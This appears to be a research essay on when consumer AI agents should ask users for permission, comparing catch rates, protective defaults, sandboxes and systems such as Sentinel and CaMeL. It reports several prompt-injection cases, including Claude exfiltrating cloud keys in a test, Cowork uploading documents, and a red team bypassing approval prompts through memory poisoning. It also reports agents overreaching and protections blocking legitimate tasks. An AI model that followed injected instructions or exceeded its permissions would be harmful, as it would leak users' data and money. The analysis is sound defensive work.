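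Participants in the study gave up little by being cautious, because nobody needed the trash bags. A user who abandons a task at home has to do it themselves or go without. The participants also had nothing else to do while they watched a recording of Operator, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor well under that condition. OpenAI's watch mode tries to create the same condition by making users supervise the agent on certain sites, but users can't supervise an agent that shops while they're asleep.

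### A study of consumers

No one has measured how often ordinary people stop a harmful action by an agent that works in their own accounts. A good study would follow people for several weeks while they used an agent they really use in daily life. The closest model is the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which students used their own phones for three weeks and could lose course credit for carelessness. In a study of agents, participants might lose part of a bonus each time they approved something harmful. There would also have to be a penalty for refusing a harmless request, such as having to do the task by hand, because otherwise participants could keep the full bonus by refusing everything.

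Researchers would plant harmful requests and intercept them so that an approval did no damage. Some requests should be obviously harmful, such as a payment to a stranger, and others should look routine, like the file for the auditor. Participants would agree beforehand that the study might include tests, without knowing when or what kind. Each person could be tested only once or twice, because people who expect tests become more alert, as Becker's students did. With one test each, the study would need about 200 people per group to have a good chance of telling a catch rate of 14% from one of 25%.

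The most useful comparison would be between people who answer every request and people who see only the requests that an automated reviewer is unsure about. Let r be the reviewer's catch rate, and let c be the share of its misses that the person catches. Together they catch r + (1 − r) × c. In Anthropic's experiment, r was 89% and c was 5%, which gives 89.6%. If people who saw only a few well-explained requests could raise c to 50%, the total would be 94.5%. If c stayed near 5%, asking them would add almost nothing to detection.

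Some participants will refuse an action for reasons other than spotting an attack, so the researchers should also ask them afterwards which of the agent's actions they had wanted. A person who stops an agent from accepting a low price for a keyboard has used the prompt well, even if no attacker was involved. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI could run this study more easily than a university, since they already have users and control the prompts. Employers have run the equivalent test on tens of thousands of staff by sending them fake phishing emails.

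## When is it worth asking the user?

A permission prompt can be worth showing even if users catch few harmful actions, as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. Herley applied this test to advice that people follow all year, but the test also works for a single request.

### The value of one prompt

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the user's catch rate, L the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, t the time the user spends on the prompt and w the value of that time. The expected value of asking is:

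p × d × L − t × w

Suppose answering a prompt takes five seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, so each prompt costs 2.8 cents. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the user catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, asking is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost more than about $2,000. At a catch rate of 5%, roughly the testers' rate after 50 prompts, it would have to cost more than about $5,600.

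The table gives the loss at which a five-second prompt breaks even.

| Harmful actions | Catch rate 5% | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,600 | $2,000 | $460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $560 | $200 | $46 |
| 1 in 100 | $56 | $20 | $5 |

The 60% column is close to the best result in Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people supervised a simulated agent for a few minutes. Those who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, about eight seconds each. The table's assumption of five seconds therefore slightly favors prompts, and using eight would raise every figure by about 60%.

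Most agent actions can't cost anyone $2,000, so most routine prompts fail this test, but a few pass easily. If the agent is about to move $20,000 out of a savings account, and one such request in 10,000 is fraudulent, even a user who catches only 13.6% of fraudulent requests prevents an average loss of 27 cents per prompt, using 2.8 cents' worth of time.

Reasoning about when to ask the user predates AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. LookOut estimated how likely the person was to want an appointment. It went ahead if this was very likely, did nothing if it was unlikely, and asked in between. Its design treated needless questions as a drawback, and it withdrew a question if the person was too busy to reply. Its mistakes were easy to undo,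 since anyone can delete a calendar entry. It also asked people only what they wanted, which is much easier to justify than asking them whether something is an attack.

### Rarity, reversibility and batching

The table shows that the value of asking depends heavily on p. A prompt that wastes the user's time on a routine action can be worthwhile on a suspicious one, so each question is worth more when a program sorts requests first and passes only the doubtful ones to the user.

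L is the loss that remains after the user has undone whatever they can. If an agent orders a $3,000 laptop by mistake, and returning it takes a $40 fee and an hour that the user values at $20, L is only $60, so a prompt is harder to justify than the laptop's price suggests. But the user can't take back a home address once the agent has sent it. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied also cared whether an action could be undone, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The second condition matters because a user who doesn't know that something went wrong won't try to undo it.

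Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. The agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user cancels, and the user can still undo the action later. This takes almost none of the user's time, but the countdown doesn't protect a user who is asleep, so it suits a returnable purchase much better than a message to a stranger.

Batching means asking about several actions at once. Ten separate prompts at five seconds each cost 28 cents of the user's time. If the user can review the same ten actions as a list in 15 seconds, the review costs about 8 cents. The list then catches more harmful actions per dollar, as long as the catch rate falls by less than 70%. It could fall that far if the harmful item is the seventh of ten and looks like the others.

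Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checks in a long task. In their model, one mistake spoils every later step. Frequent checks take up the user's time, but if a check comes late, the user may have to search back for the first error, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Their program works backward from the end of the task to find the check positions that minimize the expected total time.

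In one study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished 13.5% sooner with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the checks along the way. The study didn't test checking every step, but in earlier interviews one participant said of that option, "I'd rather do it myself".

The model assumes that a user who checks always knows whether the work so far is right. That is optimistic even for honest mistakes, since participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials that came before the model. The experiment also included no attacks. The model is a reasonable guide to spacing out checks on the quality of an agent's work, but it gives little reason to think that those checks would stop a fraud.

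### Costs that the formula leaves out

Users also refuse actions they should allow. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to review every action refused about 6% of the actions their task required. If each wrong refusal leaves the user with five minutes of work, these refusals add an average of 10 cents to the cost of each prompt about a legitimate action, several times the cost of answering it. A fuller version of the formula would subtract the chance of a wrong refusal times the cost of that refusal.

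Each prompt may also make the next one less effective, in which case a designer who considers only the time users spend answering will ask too often. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%. If prompts caused this fall, and it was steady over 50 prompts, each one lowered the rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose a later request has a 1% chance of being harmful and could lose the user $5,000. Every needless prompt before it adds 12 cents to the expected loss, about four times the value of the five seconds it takes to answer. The true figure could be much smaller, because fatigue may not explain the whole fall.

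The agent also has to wait for an answer. If it finds the last two concert tickets at three in the morning, asking may mean losing them.

Some omitted factors favour asking the user. As in Herley's calculation, L should include harm to other people, and an average understates what people would pay to avoid a disaster.

### Do better prompts raise the catch rate?

How often people refuse harmful requests depends partly on what the prompt shows. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests with the barest prompt and 76% with the best one, which described the action's combined result in a sentence. For the file of invoices, it began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The sentence did not call the action a violation, so volunteers still had to compare the action with the user's instructions.

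The best prompt also led people to refuse slightly more harmless requests, and it took them about 17 seconds longer, which costs 9 cents at $20 an hour. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the extra time is worthwhile only when a harmful request would cause a loss of more than about $3,000. If one in 100 is harmful, the threshold is about $30. Detailed prompts therefore make sense for a few doubtful requests but would be a nuisance for the rest.

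Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Compared with a plain log, the sentence reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain with only 20 people per prompt. The plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

#### Asking less often

Yan's small experiment tested whether people do better when they see only the doubtful requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away.

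One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group of 44, an AI model first approved eight of the required actions, which left ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Removing almost half the prompts saved people some time but apparently didn't make them better at blocking overreach.

A session of a few minutes is too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over weeks of use. The experiment also counted every approval outside the assigned task as a failure, though some people may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the two groups blocked about 68% and 60%.

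#### Asking in advance

A third group of 35 set standing rules before the day began. For spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, they told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who answered every prompt. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the earlier participants.)

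Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through did so because a rule allowed them. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests when prompted. The task didn't require the agent to read private information, so "never" would have blocked all of that overreach without hindering the agent's work, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

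It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Writing the rules may have reassured them, much as the alerts in "Are You Sure?" reassured people who then missed the attacks. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company couldn't tell from satisfaction surveys that its rules were protecting people less well.

Narrower permissions might make people more willing to decide in advance. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that offers a choice of limits. If an agent tries to look for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow searches in one file or in the whole folder. If the agent later tries to search the entire home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again. ConLeash determines whether a permission covers an action from the information's source, destination and sensitivity, and from what the action changes.

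Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside an ordinary permission system. They granted ConLeash's limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as the ordinary system's unlimited ones, and 15 preferred ConLeash. If a ten-second answer covers 50 later actions, the user's time costs about a tenth of a cent per action. But *Options, Not Clicks* reports what people chose and liked, which isn't evidence that they would refuse a harmful request. The limits also have to match the danger. Restricting Muse to one buyer and one listing would not have helped Robb, who needed a limit on what the messages could contain and a program that could recognise a home address in a friendly reply.

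*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of dividing permission decisions between the user and a program, across three scenarios. User input could make the agent much safer, and AI help could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. Because three programs stood in for the users, the comparison can show how much a design depends on the answers it gets, but not what real people would answer.

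None of these experiments tested a design on more than 48 human users. These samples are large enough to show that the wording and timing of a prompt matter, but too small to predict a catch rate for a product with millions of users.

### What only the user can decide

All these calculations treat the user as a fairly poor detector of harm. Prompts look far more useful for finding out what the user wants.

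Suppose 30% of online sellers would each pay $20 to avoid having a buyer come to their home. An agent that gives out addresses without asking costs its users an average of $6 per sale. Asking costs 2.8 cents per sale. Even if only 13.6% of the sellers who object read the prompt well enough to say no, asking prevents an average of 82 cents' worth of unwanted visits per sale. If everyone read the prompt properly, asking would be worthwhile even if only one seller in 720 objected.

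The numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that they could be far off without changing the answer. Attacks are rare, whereas people often want something other than what an agent assumes. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its proposed plans, far more than could plausibly have been dangerous.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that better models can't remove the need for such questions, because the model has no way to read the missing information. If a user asks an agent to sell a keyboard without stating a lowest price, nobody can deduce one from the request. They cite a study in which agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better at their tasks than agents that couldn't. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a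 stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell, so the user's private knowledge helps with detection too.

Wang and colleagues also appeal to industry practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems they reviewed asked people to approve actions as they came up, and none relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intent. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic has made automated review the default in Claude Code. The argument from missing information has held up better, but it shows only that the agent needs the information from the user at some point, not that it needs to prompt the user for every action.

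#### One rule for everyone

Michael and Roesner note that much research on agent security has developers choose one policy for every user. A single policy works where people agree. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025) found that participants made an appropriate choice about sharing meeting details 98.4% of the time, so an agent hardly needs to ask about those. But they withheld a child's name 65% of the time and passport information 54% of the time. Any single rule for sharing a child's name would go against at least a third of the participants' answers.

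Even one person's answers don't always fit a rule. Before the simulated day, Yan showed participants two examples of each kind of action and asked what the agent should do. Among the people who went on to write rules, the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases. For example, someone might let an agent pay for an airport ride but not for a lounge pass. When prompted, people also approved 24 of the 56 overreaching requests that they had earlier said the agent should never carry out. The earlier answer may have been ill-informed or the later one hasty, so an agent that has both can't easily tell which to follow.

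A user can settle some of this at the start. "Don't go below $80" takes a few seconds to say, and a program can enforce it exactly. Reviewing a plan lets the user answer several such questions at once. A program can also compare later actions with the plan, which won't include an attacker's instruction that arrives halfway through. For that to work, the limits must still apply when the agent changes its approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. They also recommend recording what the user asked for separately from what the agent has permission to do. If Robb had asked Muse to answer questions about the keyboard, that record would have covered much less than the permission he gave it to send replies.

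### Could a program predict the answer?

If an agent could predict what its user would say, it could respect their wishes without interrupting them. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking travel, saying whether the assistant could share particular data always, just this once, not this time or never. The researchers then built a program to predict the answers. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions as examples and draws on the decisions of people with similar preferences.

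Without any history from the user, the program was right 66.9% of the time. History from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%, and the program reached 85.1% overall. When it made only the decisions it was most confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time.

The 85.1% accuracy is good enough to save people some questions, but a program that always guessed "yes" would also have been right fairly often, because people agreed to share necessary data at least 72% of the time for every tool in the study. (The two figures may not cover exactly the same decisions.) At 85.1% accuracy, an agent that made ten decisions a day about sharing data would make about three mistakes every two days. Some would be harmless, such as giving a music app the wrong playlist, but others might involve a passport.

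People's choices are also likely to be hardest to predict where mistakes matter most. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and the share was similar for smart-home devices. Only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. For example, someone might give a tax program their filing status but not their Social Security number. People also chose "always share" less often in finance (22% of the time) than in entertainment (56%).

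A more basic problem is that the program learns what people clicked, which may not be what they wanted. Some requests in the study included data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time, even though every question carried a warning that the assistant might ask for too much. When they recognised it was unnecessary, they refused 62.5% of the time. A program trained on the mistaken approvals would learn to share unnecessary data, and its predictions would count as accurate.

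These people were answering 20 questions in a short paid study. Salerno's warning about learning from tired users applies more strongly to someone who has been pressing yes for months. Suppose half of an agent's users don't mind giving buyers their address and always approve, while the other half object. If the objectors read each prompt and refuse nine times out of ten, four approvals in a row make it almost certain that a user doesn't mind sharing. But if they are so tired of prompts that they refuse only 5% of the time, 81% of them will also approve four times in a row. The chance that a user with four approvals objects is then still 45%, compared with 50% before the agent asked anything.

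Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the agent should propose a rule for that recipient, ask the user to confirm it, and keep asking about new recipients. This seems more promising than giving more weight to slower answers or ignoring approvals that the user later reversed. A slow answer may only mean that the phone was in another room, and people who approve without reading may not look at the results either. The user could still confirm the rule without thinking, but because the question would be rare, the company could make it clear and hard to rush. A new seller has no past approvals, so the agent would still have to ask before the first pickup.

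## What happened when other products moved safety into defaults?

If people catch few harmful actions, a company can try to reduce the number that occur. Safety engineers use a rule called the hierarchy of hazard controls, which is to remove the hazard if possible, otherwise put a guard between it and people, and rely on warnings only for what is left. The maker of a room heater can replace the glowing element with warm water, cover the element with a grille, or print a label telling people not to touch it. Warm water protects a toddler, and so does the grille until somebody takes it off. The label protects only people who read and remember it. A protective default is most like the grille, because it protects everyone from the start but the user can usually turn it off.

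*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Lorrie Cranor, 2008) applied similar priorities to computer security. The designer first lists every point where security depends on a person doing something, then considers whether software or a default setting could do it instead. That depends on whether users are likely to know something that would lead to a better decision than the developer can build in. For the tasks that remain, the designer works out how people might fail and how to help them, for example with clearer warnings or training. The designer then goes through the list again, because an automatic method that seemed too unreliable at first may turn out to be better than people at the task. Anthropic's experiment, in which an automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, is the kind of result that should prompt designers to repeat the process.

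Cranor's example of success was antivirus software. Early programs asked the user what to do about every virus, but by 2008 many repaired or isolated infected files themselves. Users rarely know much that would help them tell whether a file contains a virus, but they may well know whether a colleague would send a particular attachment, so Cranor thought people could still be the better judges of that. She offered reasons and examples rather than measurements, but Google and Microsoft have since changed defaults on a large enough scale to test her advice.

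### Two-step verification

Two-step verification makes people prove their identity a second way after entering a password, for example by tapping a message on their phone. For a few years, according to Fortune (2021), Google encouraged people to turn it on. It then began enrolling accounts automatically, and by February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people and made the second step compulsory for over 2 million YouTube creators. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Guemmy Kim, 2022) reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among those users.

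Some of that decrease may not be due to the change. 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing the enrolled users with "those not enrolled", and HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent Fewer Hijacks* (2022) notes that Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably set up. People who had added a recovery phone number, for example, may already have been more careful.

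Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) offers more evidence that the second step works. It says the strongest forms block more than 99% of attempts to get in, even when the attacker has the right password. This is consistent with Google's 50%, because attackers have other ways in. Microsoft also describes malware that copies the token a browser keeps after a successful sign-in, which can let the thief into the account without signing in.

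Whether the change was worth the trouble depends on how many accounts attackers had been breaking into. Google didn't disclose that number, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* pointed out. Suppose the second step takes ten seconds and a user needs it twice a month, or four minutes a year. If a hijacked account takes ten hours to sort out, halving the risk saves more time than the second step takes only if attackers would otherwise break into more than 1.3% of accounts each year. The true threshold is probably lower, because a thief who controls someone's email can often reset their other passwords. But Kim gives no figures for people who turned the second step off or who lost their phone and couldn't get into their account.

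Two-step verification still takes effort but little vigilance, because a user who forgets the second step can't sign in. Vigilance does matter when a thief tries to sign in and the owner gets an approval request on their phone. Approval fatigue is a risk here again, because an owner who taps yes by reflex lets the thief in.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Companies use macros to automate routine work, and criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s. Office blocked macros until the user allowed them, but this took only one click, so criminals put instructions to click in their documents. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) points out that macros were already "blocked by default", at least technically.

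In 2022, Microsoft removed the button that let people enable macros in Office files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, people now see a warning that the source is untrusted, with a button that leads to an explanation of the risk. They can still unblock a file, but it takes several steps.

Attackers soon used macros much less. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that their use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. IBM found that spam carrying documents with the main type of macro fell by 93% year over year in 2023. Much of the early decline came before the block had fully taken effect. Microsoft announced the change in February 2022, and The Stack (2022) dates the preview to 12 April and the general release to 27 July. Attackers seem to have started moving away from macros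 as soon as they knew the block was coming, although something else may have contributed to the fall.

Attackers moved to other methods. Windows tags files that come from the internet, and Office uses the tag to decide which macros to block. Attackers began packing documents inside container files, because the documents inside often didn't get the tag. Computer Weekly reports that Proofpoint counted about 70 such campaigns in October 2021 and nearly 200 the following June. A Microsoft update then made one popular kind of container less useful, and attackers turned to malware hidden in web pages and PDFs, according to SC Media.

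By 2025, many attackers had gone back to tricking users. In an attack called ClickFix, a message persuades people to run a harmful command on their own computer. According to SC Media, citing Microsoft's 2025 report, ClickFix was how attackers first got in in 47% of attacks, ahead of phishing at 35%. These percentages don't show whether the total number of attacks rose or fell.

Let m be the share of all attacks that used macros, f the fall in macro attacks, and r the proportion of the lost attacks that criminals replaced by other means. Total attacks then fall by:

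m × f × (1 − r)

If macros had accounted for 60% of attacks, their use fell by 93%, and criminals replaced three-quarters of the lost attacks, the total would fall by only 14%. The published figures don't show what share of the lost attacks criminals actually replaced. The block did make their work harder, though. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that everyone from petty criminals to the most experienced groups had to experiment, and that no single method worked reliably enough to replace macros.

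The block also disrupted legitimate work. Microsoft paused it in early July 2022, citing only "user feedback", and resumed it later that month. Slashdot's *Microsoft Will Block Office Macros By Default Starting July 27*, quoting TechCrunch, suggests that the block had caused trouble for organisations that use macros to collect data or run routine tasks.

### Secure connections in Chrome

HTTPS encrypts data sent between a browser and a website. The older HTTP doesn't, so someone on the network can read a page or change it on the way. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of pages Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off.

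Chrome labelled the remaining pages "Not Secure". *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the label wasn't enough. People often overlook it, and it never appears when an insecure address immediately forwards them to a secure one. It also comes too late, because Chrome has already made the insecure connection before it can display the label.

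In 2022, Google added an optional setting that makes Chrome try HTTPS first and ask the user only if the site doesn't support it. In October 2025, Google announced that it would turn the setting on for everyone a year later. It started with the more than one billion people who had chosen a stricter security mode. On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that the setting was on by default for all users.

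Thompson and colleagues worried about interrupting people too often, since a warning for every insecure page would have appeared on about one page in 50. They reduced the number of warnings in two ways. Once a user accepts an insecure site, Chrome doesn't ask about it again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. Chrome also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because they can't easily get a certificate that browsers trust. These addresses were the largest source of insecure connections, and excluding them raises the share of pages that Linux users loaded securely from 84% to nearly 97%. The exemption leaves a gap that only an attacker on the same local network can use.

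In a small trial before the full release, the median Chrome user saw less than one warning a week about insecure sites. Google's early figures from the full release show that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

These figures show that a protective default doesn't have to be a nuisance, but not how much safer it made anyone. Google hasn't said how many people turned back, how many attacks the change prevented, or how many users switched the setting off. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) explains how to switch it off.

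Chrome could ask so rarely because most websites had already moved to HTTPS. When much of the web still used HTTP, Google thought a label was the strongest warning it could show without making the browser unpleasant to use. Before changing Chrome's default, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic. Many could have moved to HTTPS without much difficulty but had never got round to it, so a few engineers at one company could spare millions of visitors a warning.

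### Who controls the default

Automatic updates are probably the most familiar case of a company taking over a security task. Installing updates is security experts' favourite piece of advice, and delaying them has become more dangerous. Microsoft (2026) puts the median time from the discovery of a software flaw to a usable attack at under 24 hours, and warns that every fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Someone who installs updates only at weekends could be exposed for days.

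That is a good reason to expect automatic updates to help, but it doesn't measure how many break-ins they prevent. Automatic updates also require trust in the company, because they can send a mistake to every computer overnight as easily as a repair.

A browser company has similar power over websites. Chrome relies on certificates from outside organisations to verify a site's identity. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Google intends to make Chrome stop trusting certificate issuers that use a particular kind of cryptographic key, starting on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site that still depends on one of those keys will see a full-page warning. Google wants to protect people from emerging attacks, and hardly any users could judge whether it has chosen the right date. But website owners have only a little over three months to comply, and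 a small business that misses the announcement may lose customers.

Companies can also take too long to make a protection the default. By Sophos's count, Microsoft took more than 20 years to block macros in files from the internet by default. It already offered a setting that blocked them, but this mostly protected people who knew where to find it, and they needed the protection least.

### What carries over to agents

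Nearly everyone would have given the same answer to the questions these defaults replaced. Hardly anyone wants a thief to sign in to their account, a stranger's document to run a program, or a page to travel unencrypted when it could be encrypted. The software could also use a simple test, such as whether a file had come from the internet. Some agent decisions have equally obvious answers. Nobody wants an agent to send out a password reset code because of an instruction in a comment on a restaurant page. But no tag marks that comment as hostile, so the agent's developers have a harder job than Chrome's did.

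Many other decisions, such as whether a buyer may come to a seller's home, have no answer that suits everyone. A default can still be useful if one kind of mistake does much less harm than the other.

In the previous section's invented example, 30% of sellers would each pay $20 to avoid a visit, so an agent that shares addresses without asking costs sellers an average of $6 per sale. If the agent asks first, but the sellers who object refuse only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the average is still about $5.20. A third agent might never share an address until the seller changes a setting, which takes a minute of the seller's time, worth 33 cents. Even if all of the other 70% change it, the cost averages 23 cents per seller and is incurred only once. But this default loses its advantage over asking if half of that 70% never find the setting and each lose a sale worth $15 to them.

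The history of macros suggests that how easily users can override a default matters as much as the default. Office blocked macros both before and after 2022, but before then a user could lift the block with one click while trying to read a document. "Allow Always", which Matt Robb pressed, is a similar button. A company could keep that button for ordinary replies and put permission to share an address elsewhere, so that a seller would have to look for it.

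Attackers will also target the settings that let users turn off safe defaults, and a setting offers little protection if an email can rewrite it. Microsoft's 2026 summary reports that its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, got past agents' approval prompts by planting a policy in an agent's memory.

Companies that sell agents could also copy how Google introduced its change to Chrome. Google offered the change as an option, ran a small trial to count the interruptions, extended the setting to a large group, and then turned it on for everyone. That took four years. An agent's maker could move faster, but it would have to measure harm as well as interruptions. If it blocked one kind of attack, as Microsoft did with macros, it would need to know how many users were still harmed, by any route.

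## How well do agents' built-in protections work without the user?

Some built-in protections limit what an agent can reach. These limits work even when nobody recognises the danger, but they allow harmful actions as well as useful ones within that reach. Other protections check what the agent is about to do and block some actions, but the judgement about which to block is sometimes wrong.

### Sandboxes

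Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Since the agent can do little harm within those limits, it doesn't have to ask permission for every step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures the drop in interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

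A sandbox is most useful when an attack has fooled both the user and the agent. In a controlled test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work, and the colleague gave it to Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud login keys to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a program checking whether Claude was following the user's wishes would not have flagged it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent can open and where it can send data would have stopped the attack.

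But a sandbox has to have openings, and data can leave through them. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because Cowork can't run without them. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic has since closed this gap. It says the part that failed was one it had built itself, while the well-tested commercial and open-source parts of its sandboxes worked as intended.

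Consumer agents need more outside access than coding agents do, because email, shopping and selling all involve other people, while much programming can be done in a closed folder. Muse shared Matt Robb's address through a Facebook account it was supposed to use, so even a perfect sandbox would not have prevented the leak.

Anthropic thinks people who can't judge a shell command need firmer limits than developers do, so its Cowork agent runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen and the services they connect. One setting lets the agent edit files in a folder but not delete them. This would have prevented some of the accidents Zhong and colleagues collected, though an agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it.

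### Passwords, cards and spending caps

An agent can't leak a password it has never seen. Muse keeps passwords, including those the user types into its browser, in separate storage. Claude Duet, an agent that monitors a person's connected apps, also works without seeing passwords or sign-in tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).

Hiding the password from an agent doesn't stop it from misusing the account, because it can send an email without knowing the password. Hiding the password also doesn't protect secrets stored inside the account, such as the password reset code in OpenAI's example of an attack. Similarly, a one-time card number doesn't stop a dishonest shop from taking the first payment.

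A spending cap limits that loss as well. If an agent can spend $100 a week and its user checks the bank statement every four weeks, the most it can waste before anyone notices is $400. The cap has to apply to total spending, though, because an agent with only a $100 limit on each purchase could still make 20 bad purchases in a day.

A program can enforce a spending cap exactly, without judging whether a purchase is sensible. Choosing the amount is harder. Someone who wants an agent to book $600 flights has to risk a $600 mistake, unless the agent asks about large purchases separately. Caps therefore suit groceries better than travel, and they don't limit losses that don't involve money.

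Muse's permissions can cover a single transaction or a limited period, Axios reports. This is close to a cap, but a limit enforced by a bank or card company would be stronger because it would hold even if the agent's software failed. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are competing to set the standard for payments by agents, according to Forkast, so they may be able to offer such a limit.

### Muse and Sentinel

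Muse combines several of these protections. Its virtual machine contains a browser and the user's data. Sentinel, the program that checks outgoing actions, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and SiliconANGLE quotes a Meta vice president, Tarek Sheasha, as saying the agent can't override Sentinel. If a hidden instruction in an email took control of Muse, the attacker would still have to get an action past Sentinel.

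How much Sentinel stops depends on the permissions it enforces. A user can let Muse read email but not send it, which gives Sentinel a clear rule to apply. A permission as broad as Robb's "Allow Always" leaves it much less to enforce.

Meta's launch description gives no figures for how many harmful actions Sentinel catches or how many legitimate ones it blocks. Those figures matter because the agent itself can be fooled. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model behind Muse, is susceptible to prompt injection when it acts as an agent, as are many competing models. Meta wrote the report when it released Muse Spark for its Meta AI chatbot, and the model may have improved since. But prompt injection also sometimes got past Muse's guardrails in tests before its launch, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

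The virtual machine protects users from each other and from outsiders, but not from Meta. Company policy forbids staff to look inside it, but David Singleton told Wired that Meta technically could. By the end of 2026, Meta plans to release a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

### Keeping outside text from giving orders

CaMeL, a research system, is designed so that text an agent reads can't direct its actions. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes a short program of steps. The system then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a rule before each action. If a user asks the agent to send Anna a summary of the day's news, a hidden instruction on a news page might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

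The weakness of this design is that people sometimes want outside text to decide what the agent does. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has also planted an instruction to redirect a different payment. CaMeL refused to change the rent, even to the correct amount, presumably because the amount came from a document that an attacker could have altered.

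Ajar measures how much unnecessary power a protection leaves an agent. For 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, it tests whether the protection would allow actions the task needs and actions it doesn't. Unneeded actions count for more if they would do more harm, so an irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27 times as much as a harmless look at a file. The table shows results for five protections that all relied on the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.

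| Protection | Unneeded actions allowed, weighted by harm | Planted attacks allowed | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which predicts the user's decisions | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 21.6 points |
| Progent, which lists allowed actions for each task | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 0 points |
| AC4A, which sets access rules at the start | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 35.1 points |
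| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 3.4 points |

If the agent had attempted the planted attacks, auto mode would have let through 13% of them and CaMeL less than 3%. But CaMeL also prevented the agent from finishing about a fifth of its tasks, which few consumers would tolerate.

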